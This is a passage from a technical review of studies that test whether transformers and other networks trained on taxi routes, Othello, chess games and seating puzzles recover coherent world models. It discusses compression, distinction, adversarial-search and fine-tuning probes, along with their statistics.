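The same effect appeared in transformers trained on routes through graphs of 100 nodes. On a random graph, the total probability of illegal moves rose from 0.005 with next-token prediction to 0.015 with four-token prediction. On a graph that resembled a street network, it rose from 0.002 to 0.011.

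A shared symbol is also weak evidence of a shared state. The taxi data has only eight directions, so two taxis at opposite ends of Manhattan will often both go north three moves from now. The pull also acts on such pairs, so it could reduce fragmentation and increase conflation at the same time.

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues add two terms to the loss. The first pulls the vector for a prediction k steps ahead towards the vector the model produces when it reaches that step. The second pulls the same prediction vector towards the model's stored representation of the correct symbol. The first term resembles next-latent prediction, except that the predicting layer doesn't receive the moves in between. On the random graph, the remedy brought the legal probability for four-token prediction back up to 0.990.

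The second term was essential. In one test without it, on a street-like graph, the average similarity was 0.81 between vectors for the same position and goal, but 0.68 between vectors for unrelated positions and goals. The model had made nearly all the vectors similar, and similarity between vectors for the same state is only useful if different states have distinct vectors.

For Manhattan, Zhong and colleagues trained on the shortest-paths rides for 30 passes. The standard errors are about 0.01 for compression and recall and 0.015 for distinction precision and detours.

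| Training objective | Similarity of vectors for the same state | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.693 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| Four-token | 0.722 | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 0.708 |
| Eight-token | 0.820 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| Four-token with remedy | 0.791 | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 0.727 |
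| Eight-token with remedy | 0.851 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

Multi-token prediction alone made no clear difference to compression. With the remedy, eight-token prediction gained 0.035 on compression over next-token prediction, about two standard errors, and its gain on detours is similarly uncertain. The clearest change was a drop in distinction precision from 0.357 to 0.285, more than three standard errors. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that their remedy eases, which is true of the four-token version but not the eight-token one.

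All five models still fail more than 85 per cent of compression pairs, and a single detour causes most rides to fail. The random-walk models score around 0.5 on compression with plain next-token prediction, so for these taxi models the choice of training rides matters far more than any of the objectives tried so far.

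## Othello and chess models trained on random and on expert games

The taxi model trained on random walks did far better than the two trained on sensible routes, and Vafa and colleagues found an even wider gap in Othello. They tested two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on 20 million random games and the other on about 112,000 championship games. The network trained on random games nearly passes both tests, while the one trained on championship games fails badly. In chess, training on random games doesn't give such a clear advantage, so it's doubtful that the kind of game explains the whole gap in Othello.

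### Openings that reach the same board

The compression test needs two openings that lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues took these from their 1,000 simulated random games. Nearly all such boards must come from the first eight or nine moves, because 1,000 games give only about 500,000 pairs of games, and with about five legal moves at each turn there are already some 390,000 openings of eight moves. The rest of the test works as it does for taxi rides.

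The distinction test paired different boards reached by openings of the same length and estimated the true boundary from 30 random continuations, each played to the end of the game.

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A compression score of 0.98 is hard to reach. The 30 continuations for each pair contain about 1,500 moves, so if mismatches were independent, at most about one move in 75,000 could be a mismatch.

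The 0.01 threshold suits the model trained on random games. If those games pick evenly among the legal moves, every legal move has a true probability of at least 1/60, because there are only 60 squares to play on. The taxi's random walks also kept the probabilities of legal turns well above the threshold, yet the model trained on them failed half its pairs. One likely reason for the difference is that the taxi test often used destinations much further away than those in training, whereas the Othello test uses the same kind of random game that the model learned from. The championship model's test does differ from its training, since many of the test openings are probably ones that no champion would play.

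Vafa and colleagues also ran a detour test, replacing some of the model's moves with other legal ones. The table gives the share of games that stayed legal.

| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random | Random games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial | Championship games | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
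| Adversarial | Random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

A game lasts about 60 moves, so at a detour rate of 1 per cent about 55 per cent of games have no detour (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). The championship model kept 66 per cent of games legal, so some games with detours must have stayed legal. The figures roughly fit a rule in which each random detour leads to an illegal move with probability 0.7. At a detour rate of 10 per cent, that rule would leave 1 to 2 per cent of games legal, and the measured figure is 5 per cent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

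The perfect score without detours may mean very little, because a model that always plays its most likely move from the starting position plays the same game every time.

### Legal moves that experts avoid

The main objection to the championship scores is that experts hardly ever play some legal moves. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and champions choose one of three good ones 99.5 per cent of the time. The other seven share the remaining 0.5 per cent, or about 0.07 per cent each. A model with exactly these probabilities would be scored as rejecting all seven. Balogh and Jelasity similarly argue that training on next-token prediction with good games gives a model no way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. *Tracking World States with Language Models* argues more generally that the usual legality measures for chess ignore differences in strategic importance between moves.

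The objection alone could explain the low recall of 27 per cent. In the example, the model accepts three legal moves out of ten. If that were typical, a random one-move separating continuation would pass the threshold 30 per cent of the time, and a two-move continuation 9 per cent of the time. Precision would also fall, because the model can accept a move on one board and reject it on another where it is legal but bad.

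Failures on the compression test are harder to explain this way, because that test compares the model's predictions only with each other. If expert play depended on the board alone, an ideal predictor would reject the same bad moves after two openings that reach the same board, and so would pass. The objection applies here only if the route to a board carries information about the players.

In human chess games, earlier moves can help predict later ones even when the position is the same, because they carry information about the players' skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million human games from Lichess. A linear probe on the larger network could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. A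 clumsy opening suggests a weak player, who is more likely to play badly later. An ideal predictor might therefore give a bad move a probability just above the threshold after one opening and just below it after another that reaches the same position, and so fail the compression test without making a mistake. With 1,500 moves in every pair, small differences like this could push a score close to zero. It is unknown whether they did so for the championship model.

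The threshold can't explain the detour failures, because that test checks only whether the model's most likely move is legal. Even on ordinary championship games, this model's top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, or about three times in a 60-move game. So the model's representation of the rules or the board is incomplete, though the threshold probably makes the gaps look larger.

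Those gaps may come from training on too few games. The random set was almost 180 times as large. Karvonen suspected the small dataset was the problem, so he moved to chess, where far more human games are available.

### Searching for games that force an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity, in their February 2026 paper, avoid the threshold by checking only the move that a model actually chooses. Let m(h) be the model's chosen move after a history h, and let Next(h) be the set of legal next moves. The model is sound if

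m(h) is in Next(h), for every legal history h that has at least one legal next move.

Soundness is an all-or-nothing version of the legal-move rate, so a single illegal move disproves it and shows that the model hasn't recovered the rules. Like the rate, it ignores every move that the model doesn't choose. A sound model can still conflate most states, as does the rule for the corridor that always reverses the last step.

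It would take far too long to check every chess game, so Balogh and Jelasity search for counterexamples. An adversary plays White and makes only legal moves. The model plays Black and always picks its most likely reply. The adversary wins if the model makes an illegal move or declares the game over when it isn't. They compare five ways of choosing White's moves:

- The illegal move oracle tries each legal move and picks the one after which some illegal reply has the highest probability.
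- The board state oracle picks the move after which a probe makes the largest error in reading the board.
- Adversarial detours, taken from Vafa and colleagues, use the legal move that the model ranks lowest.
- Random moves serve as a simple baseline.
- In the last version, White plays the model's own favourite legal move, so the model in effect plays against itself while the program corrects White's errors.

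Every method except random moves would always produce the same game from a given opening, so Balogh and Jelasity start from 1,000 different ten-move openings taken from the model's training data.

They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three are Millionbase, with 500,000 high-quality games; Stockfish, with 8 million games played by the Stockfish chess program against engines of varying strength; and Lichess, with 16 million human games. No training game is longer than 150 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately.

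The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second, called the probability distribution objective, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal options, which teaches the rules much more directly. The other two each add a linear probe to one of these objectives and train it together with the model to predict the board.

### Success rates

None of the 24 models is sound. The table shows the results for next-token training. The last column uses a variant of the illegal move oracle that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the most likely one.

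| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Attack success: random moves | Attack success: model's own moves | Attack success: summed illegal replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34% | 95.4% | 41.9% | 100.0% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14% | 85.4% | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 67.3% | 17.2% | 99.4% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.40% | 82.3% | 51.3% | 100.0% |
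| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77% | 14.9% | 19.0% | 64.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85% | 10.7% | 28.7% | 48.1% |

The original oracle beats the model trained on 10 million random games 97.2 per cent of the time and beats the Lichess model about 39 per cent of the time. The two models have almost the same legal-move rate, so that rate does not predict the difference in how they perform under attack.

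Adversarial detours are a weak attack. Against the chess model trained on 10 million random games, they succeed 51.6 per cent of the time, less often than random moves. A move to which the model assigns a low probability doesn't necessarily cause it to make an error. Adversarial detours were also the hardest test of the random-game model in Othello, so its near-perfect record there doesn't show that it would withstand a search for illegal replies. Balogh and Jelasity ran that search only on chess.

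Their results also held for the LLaMA architecture. The 24 additional models they trained with it were even less sound. Most attacks also became more successful when the models chose moves by sampling from the four most likely tokens, as text generators often do.

### Why random games were not clearly better in chess

In the table, the large Stockfish and Lichess models look far more robust to random moves than the model trained on 10 million random games. The amount of data can't explain the whole difference, since the random games contain 969 million moves and the Stockfish games only 642 million. Much of it comes from how long the games last and what counts as a failure.

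Balogh and Jelasity also report how many successes came from illegal moves and how many from false game endings. For several models, these two counts add up to less than the total. They don't explain the shortfall, but most of the missing cases are probably games that went past 150 moves, where many of the models suddenly break down. The next table shows the results against random moves, with the shortfall in its own column. Game length excludes the opening.

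| Training games and objective | Total failures | Illegal move | False ending | Unexplained | Average length (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million, next-token | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 106.5 |
| Random, 10 million, distribution | 87.4% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 131.3 |
| Stockfish, next-token | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 51.8 |
| Stockfish, distribution | 91.3% | 17.8% | 2.3% | 71.2% | 129.1 |
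| Lichess, next-token | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 50.4 |
| Lichess, distribution | 91.4% | 15.1% | 1.6% | 74.7% | 131.7 |

A model that has learned to play well presumably checkmates a random opponent quickly, which gives it fewer chances to make a mistake. The Lichess model's games last about 50 moves, of which it makes 25. The model trained on random games was not trained to win, so its games last twice as long and often reach 150 moves.

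The random-game model makes an illegal move in about 0.17 per cent of its replies, the Lichess model in 0.19 per cent and the Stockfish model in 0.47 per cent. By this measure the random-game model is about as good as the Lichess model and better than the Stockfish model. The 67 and 11 per cent in the first table mostly reflect things other than the rate of illegal moves.

Balogh and Jelasity see the breakdown after 150 moves as a sign that the models lack a representation of the board that is independent of game length. The architecture could also be the cause. These models use GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training games were never trained. The paper's LLaMA models encode sequence position differently, and some of them can still produce legal moves after move 150.

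False endings also complicate the comparison. Under the original oracle, the random-game model made an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games and wrongly ended 50.2 per cent. The Lichess model failed in one of these two ways in about 39 per cent of games, so it still does better under this attack, though most of its advantage may come from fewer false endings.

A model trained on human games can predict a false ending without having the rules wrong. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns, agrees to a draw or runs out of time, so a good model of these players should sometimes predict that the game will stop. When the Lichess model plays against itself, 21.2 per cent of games fail because of a false ending and only 3.0 per cent because of an illegal move. Dropping the threshold solves the problem of legal but bad moves, but counting these endings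 as errors creates a similar one.

The expert models also benefit from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attacks on the Lichess model with openings made of random moves.

| Opening | Random moves succeed | Illegal move oracle succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

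They conclude that the model hasn't captured the abstract rules. But some of the increase may come from longer games. Karvonen found that 20 random moves cut his larger network's win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent. Strengthening the network's internal signal for skilled play raised the rate to 43.2 per cent. It seems that the random moves lead the network to predict weak play, and so to play weakly. A weaker player takes longer to win, so it has to make more replies and has more chances to go wrong. A 60-move opening also starts the game much closer to the 150-move limit.

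When the training sets are the same size, neither random nor expert games are clearly better. The model trained on 500,000 random games and the one trained on 500,000 Millionbase games have nearly the same legal-move rate. Against random moves, the random-game model makes an illegal move in 60.9 per cent of games and the Millionbase model in 72.4 per cent, but the random-game model also produces far more false endings.

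The chess results suggest that a small training set was a major reason the championship Othello model failed so often. When White plays at random, half of the moves in a chess game are random, roughly as in the Othello test with 50 per cent random detours. In that test, the championship model made only legal moves in 1 per cent of games. In chess, the Millionbase model completed 18 per cent of games without a failure, and the Lichess model, trained on 32 times as many games, completed 89 per cent. The games and the tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model trained on expert games clearly doesn't have to fail at the first unusual move.

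The results for models trained on the probability distribution objective support the objection about bad moves. These models were trained on the same expert positions as the next-token models, but their training targets gave bad legal moves as much probability as good ones. The moves they assign a probability above 0.01 match the legal moves much better than those of the next-token models do. So expert games contain enough varied positions for a network to learn which moves are legal, as long as training doesn't also push the probability of bad legal moves towards zero.

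### How much a forced error reveals

A single illegal move proves that a model is unsound, but it doesn't show how common such errors are. The model trained on 10 million random games makes a legal move 99.86 per cent of the time in ordinary games. Over the 53 replies in an average game against random moves, the chance of at least one illegal move would be

1 − 0.9986⁵³ ≈ 0.07.

The measured figure is 9.3 per cent, so random moves hardly make illegal replies more frequent. The illegal move oracle makes them much more frequent, forcing one in 44.5 per cent of games. Games against it last only about 26 replies on average, so the rate per reply is roughly twelve times the ordinary one. There must be positions where the model is prone to illegal moves and which an opponent can deliberately reach. The oracle's success rate doesn't measure how many such positions there are, or how often a player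 would reach them by accident.

The search also doesn't look for legal moves that a model wrongly rules out, or compare two histories that reach the same board, so it can't distinguish fragmentation from conflation.

The cause of an error is also often unclear. If the model tries to move from an empty square or move an opponent's piece, it is probably tracking the board incorrectly. Balogh and Jelasity found that other mistakes were more common, such as moving a blocked piece or putting the king next to the enemy king. These could come from tracking the board incorrectly or from having learned the rules poorly.

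### Whether the moves depend on the board that a probe reads

A wrong internal board does not seem to cause the illegal moves, because an adversary that confuses the board is one of the weaker attacks. This adversary, the board state oracle, does make the probe less accurate. But against the model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeds 54.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for random moves.

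The illegal moves support the same conclusion. In the taxi model, many illegal turns would have been legal at the intersection where the model wrongly placed the taxi. Under the board state oracle, only 14 per cent of the random-game model's illegal moves and 19 per cent of the Lichess model's would be legal on the board that the probe reads.

Training the probe together with the model doesn't help much either. On the largest datasets, these joint probes recover the board almost perfectly, but the illegal move oracle still beats the random-game model 97.6 per cent of the time. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a newer benchmark, trains models to predict the exact board after a sequence of moves from real games. A high score would show that a network can compute the board, but the joint-probe results show that such a network can still choose illegal moves.

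Balogh and Jelasity calculated which changes to the last layer's activations would most improve the predicted move and which would most improve the predicted board. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board a probe reads has no causal role in most of the models.

That conclusion is too broad, because all their probes read the last layer, after nearly all of the network's computation. A network could use the board state in its middle layers to find the legal moves and have little need for it by the last layer. Karvonen's networks fit this description. His probes worked best at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16, and the best one misclassified only 0.4 per cent of squares. The separately trained probe on Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model misclassifies 3 per cent, or about two squares per board.

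Karvonen trained networks on the same collection of Lichess games, but they processed the games one character at a time. He also tested whether the internal board affects a model's moves. He chose a piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. Without the edit, the illegal moves were typically attempts to move the missing piece. This is strong evidence that a chess model trained only to predict the next symbol can use an internal board. Repeating the board state attack with a probe on a middle layer would show whether errors in that board also cause illegal moves.

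## Seating puzzles given to large language models

The taxi, Othello and chess networks learned only from sequences of moves. Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to eight general-purpose language models, including GPT-4, using logic puzzles about who sits where. The researchers concluded that a language model can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model. The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion, because the models reasoned in writing before every answer, and the results don't distinguish a slip in that reasoning from a wrong idea of the situation.

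### The puzzle as an automaton

Three people, A, B and C, sit in a row of three seats, numbered 1 to 3. Each symbol in the sequence is a whole statement, such as "A is in seat 1" or "B is 2 seats away from C". The state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with all the statements so far. A new statement is legal if it fits at least one of those arrangements.

ACB means that A is in seat 1, C in seat 2 and B in seat 3. Six arrangements are possible at the start, and the statement "C is in seat 2" leaves two of them, ACB and BCA. A different history, "A is 1 seat away from C" followed by "B is 1 seat away from C", leaves the same two, because only the person in the middle sits next to both of the others. The two histories share no statements but lead to the same state, so the same statements can follow each.

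| Next statement | Legal after either history? | Arrangements left |
|---|---|---|
| A is in seat 1 | yes | ACB |
| B is in seat 1 | yes | BCA |
| A is 2 seats away from B | yes | ACB, BCA |
| B is in seat 2 | no | none |
| A is 1 seat away from B | no | none |

If two histories leave the same seatings possible, a model that accepts "A is in seat 1" after one and rejects it after the other has fragmented the state. The history "C is in seat 2" leaves ACB and BCA, whereas "A is in seat 1" leaves ABC and ACB. The statement "B is in seat 1" is legal after the first history but contradicts the second, so a model that accepts it after both has conflated two different states.

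If statements can mention only seat numbers and distances, there are 15 different statements and 19 states, not counting the reject state. One state leaves all six arrangements open, three leave four, nine leave two and six leave one. No two of these states allow the same set of next statements, so one more statement is always enough to tell two states apart. In the corridor, by contrast, positions 2 and 3 allowed the same next moves.

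### Asking for a verdict

Vafa and colleagues couldn't read the language models' token probabilities, and summing over all the reasoning a model might write before an answer would have taken far too much computation. They asked the models for their judgments instead.

1. Draw up to two statements at random. The arrangements they leave open are the state.
2. Build two histories for this state by adding random statements that fit all of its arrangements, until no other arrangement is left.
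3. Choose five candidate statements, half the time from the legal ones and half the time from all possible statements.
4. Ask the model about each candidate after each history, and encourage it to reason step by step. A program reads the verdict that follows the word "Answer:".
5. Score the state 0 if any candidate gets different verdicts after the two histories, and 1 otherwise.

They repeated this for 100 states, which must have included many repeats if there are only 19. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. For distinction recall, the researchers drew five statements from the true boundary between two states. They left out distinction precision because estimating each model's own boundary would have required too many queries.

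The language model gives a plain verdict, which needs no acceptance threshold, so the objections to ε don't apply to these scores. But a verdict is a different kind of evidence from the moves a taxi model accepts, because the taxi model could make those moves itself. The language model judges someone else's statement, and it might judge badly even if it can write consistent statements of its own. It is also given the whole history with each question, so it can work out from scratch which seating arrangements are still possible.

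### The scores from 2024

The researchers also gave the models puzzles whose statements allow only one seating arrangement, and asked where one of the people sits. For example, if B is in seat 3 and 1 seat away from A, then C must be in seat 1. The table shows each model's test scores and the share of these puzzles it solved. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
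|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Verdicts at random | – | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Always "valid" | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |

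GPT-4 solved every puzzle but gave consistent verdicts for only about one state in five. GPT-3.5 did better on compression, but its recall was lower than random verdicts would achieve. GPT-3.5 may have tended to give the same verdict regardless of the statements, which would explain both results.

The paper's text contradicts its table in both the preprint and the conference version. The main text states that no model scored above 40 per cent on compression, and the appendix that none scored above 0.35, but the table lists Qwen 1.5 (110B) at 0.53. The standard error is 0.05, so chance can't account for the gap. Without the Qwen 1.5 (110B) row, both statements would be true, since the next-highest score is Mixtral's 0.35. The researchers probably added that model late and didn't revise the text. If so, 0.53 is the figure to use, and their statement that models were inconsistent more than half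 the time is wrong for this model. The preprint also mentions similar results for five people, but the conference version doesn't.

### What an inconsistent verdict shows

Inconsistent verdicts count as fragmentation even if the model's idea of the state was right. As with the taxi models, one mismatch is enough to fail, so the scores make the individual verdicts look worse than they were. Suppose the two verdicts on a candidate differ with probability d, independently for each of the five candidates. GPT-4's score then implies

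(1 − d)⁵ = 0.21, so d ≈ 0.27.

A model that always worked out the right arrangements but misjudged a random 16 per cent of statements could have had GPT-4's compression score, since 2 × 0.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.27. The same error rate would give a recall of 0.84² ≈ 0.71, which is higher than the measured 0.56, so the real errors can't have been spread this evenly. For instance, GPT-4 may have been worse at spotting contradictions than at accepting legal statements.

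The wording of the question could also affect the scores. After "C is in seat 2", the statement "A is in seat 1" is possible but not implied, so a model that took "valid" to mean "implied by the statements" would reject it. This reading would lower recall, because many boundary statements are possible but not implied. It would lower the compression score only if the model switched between the two readings, because what is implied, like what is possible, depends only on the open arrangements.

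*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested how much a model's written reasoning controls what it does next. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, acted as an agent that moves files which may be locked. The experiment used pairs of histories that differed in whether the lock was on, and swapped the reasoning that the model had written for each. The model's choice of files then largely followed the swapped reasoning, even where the history included an explicit notice that the lock had changed. If GPT-4 behaved similarly, a mistake in one line of its reasoning could have produced a wrong verdict even if it had represented the arrangements correctly beforehand. The experiment also gives reason for caution about readouts of the state, because editing only the explicit remarks about the lock shifted the readout but changed the model's move in just one pair.

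A baseline would help to separate these causes, but Vafa and colleagues don't report one. The simplest is to ask the same question again, with the model sampling its reasoning because greedy decoding would mostly return the same answer. Another is to reorder the statements or make trivial changes to their wording. If GPT-4's verdicts differed 25 per cent of the time between two orderings of the same statements, nearly all of the estimated 27 per cent would be general instability. A rate of 2 per cent would mean that the model has real trouble recognising that two different descriptions leave the same arrangements open.

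Even then, the model could be failing either to work out the arrangements or to judge the candidate against them. Giving it the list of open arrangements instead of the statements would remove the first step, so any remaining inconsistency in its verdicts would come from the judging. The puzzle is small enough to test all this thoroughly, because 19 states and 15 statements make only 285 questions with one description of each state.

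*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses a control of this kind on seven frontier models, though it tests probabilities rather than legal statements. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent, and the chance of a late train at 50 per cent if it rains and 10 per cent if it doesn't. Its overall chance of a late train should then be

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 per cent.

If the model gives a different figure when asked directly, its judgements are incoherent. The study separates the gap between the two figures into the part that comes from rewording the questions and the part that persists. The gap averaged within about 2 percentage points for two of the seven models, and in every model, large gaps were a sign of inaccurate answers.

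### Later tests with equivalent descriptions

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the seating test with models from 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 scores describe only older models.

The closest later test is an ordering puzzle in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). The puzzle describes each neighbouring pair in a line of people with a sentence such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A second version rewords some sentences ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them, but the order of the line stays the same. A model that keeps track of the order should give the same answer to both versions.

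GPT-4.1, answering without written reasoning, gave matching answers 97.5 per cent of the time in puzzles with 4 people and 67.3 per cent of the time in puzzles with 1,024. Random answers would match half the time. Average accuracy can hide this instability. GPT-5-mini got 70 per cent of the original versions right and 72 per cent of the rewritten ones, but in about a third of pairs it got only one version right.

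Jiang and Zhai also separate the effect of order from that of wording. Shuffling the sentences alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Turning every sentence round as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and its agreement by 12.4 points, so wording had a much larger effect than order. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent. It answered "yes" 78 per cent of the time, although "yes" was correct only half the time. This looks more like a bias towards one answer than an incorrect representation of the line.

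Written reasoning removed nearly all of the inconsistency on lines of up to 1,024 people. The table shows GPT-5.4's results at different reasoning-effort settings. The last column converts the agreement rate to the stricter scale of the seating test by calculating how often five independent pairs would all agree.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Same answer to both | Five agreements in a row |
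|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0.31 |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 0.82 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 0.92 |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.97 |

These figures can't replace new seating scores, because the ordering puzzle requires less of the model. Its question is always about the two ends of the line, and the person at the front appears in only one sentence, always as the one in front. That sentence is enough to answer the question, so the model never has to reconstruct the line. In the seating puzzle, a verdict can depend on several statements together. Jiang and Zhai also note that a pair of answers can't show whether a model misread the description or reasoned badly from it. Still, a model that reasons can clearly give very consistent answers to two descriptions of the same situation, though the 2024 scores might lead a reader to doubt it.

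The consistency fell in a separate test that used puzzles with 2,048 people. This test also changed how the puzzles were presented, so length may not be the only cause. At high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94 per cent of the original versions right but only 65 per cent of the rewritten ones, and its answers to the two versions agreed 67 per cent of the time. At low effort, agreement was higher, at 82.5 per cent, although accuracy was only 64.5 per cent on the original versions and 53 per cent on the rewritten ones. Much of that agreement must have come from giving the same wrong answer twice.

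## Learning new tasks that depend on the state

Compression, distinction and detour tests examine a trained model on the task it was trained on. How a model learns a new task can also show whether it has recovered the state. Suppose someone who knows the four-position corridor hears a bell after the walk R. If they know that the bell depends on position, they should expect it after RRL too, because both walks end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues (2025) test whether trained networks generalise this way. They report that most do so poorly, and that the networks tend to treat states with the same legal next moves alike. Their results on a short line of positions are convincing. The Othello scores are harder to interpret, and the tendency to group states by legal next moves explains little of the poor generalisation in either setting.

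### Random labels for the states

The new tasks are artificial, so that nothing except the state determines the right answer.

1. Toss a coin for every state to give it a label, 0 or 1. All histories that end in a state share its label.
2. Pick 100 histories at random and fine-tune the network on their labels. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network on a new task, here with all its weights free to change.
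3. Record the label that the network now predicts for each held-out history.
4. Return to the original network and repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.
5. Take pairs of held-out histories and count how often the two predictions agree.

Many rules fit any set of 100 labels, and a network learns one of them. A network's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn, so Vafa and colleagues call the method an inductive bias probe. This probe retrains the network, unlike probes that read its activations.

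In the corridor, one run might label positions 1 to 4 as 0, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the sample contains R with the label 1 and RR with the label 0. A network that generalises by position will predict 1 after RRL, even though the sample has no label for that walk. A network that can't tell positions 2 and 3 apart will give R and RR the same prediction in every run.

### The two scores

Let m(h) be the label that a fine-tuned network predicts for a history h. Two shares, averaged over all the runs, summarise the results:

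a = share of pairs with m(h₁) = m(h₂), when h₁ and h₂ end in the same state

b = share of pairs with m(h₁) = m(h₂), when h₁ and h₂ end in different states

A perfect learner has a = 1. Its b is 1/2 rather than 0, because two independent coin tosses match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both shares so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which amounts to

same-state score = 2a − 1

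different-state score = 2(1 − b).

They call the two scores the inductive bias towards respecting state and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state. A network that always predicts 0 scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one that guesses at random scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so neither score means much alone.

The same-state score parallels the compression test, and the different-state score parallels the distinction test. But the new scores don't require an acceptance threshold, and a single mismatch lowers them only slightly instead of making the whole pair fail. They also depend only on whether two states are equal, so it doesn't matter whether a state labels an Othello disc as black or as belonging to the player whose turn it is.

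The bigger difference is that these scores measure how a network learns new tasks. A network could pass the earlier tests by accepting exactly the legal continuations after every history, yet still score badly here. For example, if a walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stand still, the best prediction at positions 2, 3 and 4 is the same, one third for each move. Hu and colleagues proved that a perfect next-token predictor's final vector doesn't have to distinguish histories that lead to different positions but the same prediction. If it doesn't, an output layer for a new task starts without the information it needs, and fine-tuning has to bring that information forward from earlier layers.

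### Results on the line

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network: two recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM), two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and a transformer. The recurrent networks and state-space models carry forward a summary of fixed size. After next-token training, all five networks' top predictions were always legal on the line and were legal at least 99.2 per cent of the time in Othello. The researchers also ran the procedure on networks with random weights. Each cell in the table gives the result for random weights, then the result for the pretrained network. Most standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03.

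| Network | Line of five: same state | Line of five: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
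| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

In the line results, the pretrained transformer's scores of 0.48 and 0.68 mean that its predictions agreed for 74 per cent of pairs at the same position and 66 per cent of pairs at different positions. The LSTM's scores of 0.78 and 0.92 correspond to agreement rates of 89 and 54 per cent. A perfect learner would have rates of 100 and 50 per cent.

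With random weights, the transformer's two rates are both about 63 per cent, so it almost ignored position when generalising. Next-token training therefore taught it something about position, but much less than it taught the LSTM. One plausible reason is that a transformer has less need to summarise the walk, as with the taxi rides.

A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain these scores. A hundred labels almost certainly include each of the five positions several times, which is enough to determine the whole task, and a learner with access to the position would only need to remember five answers.

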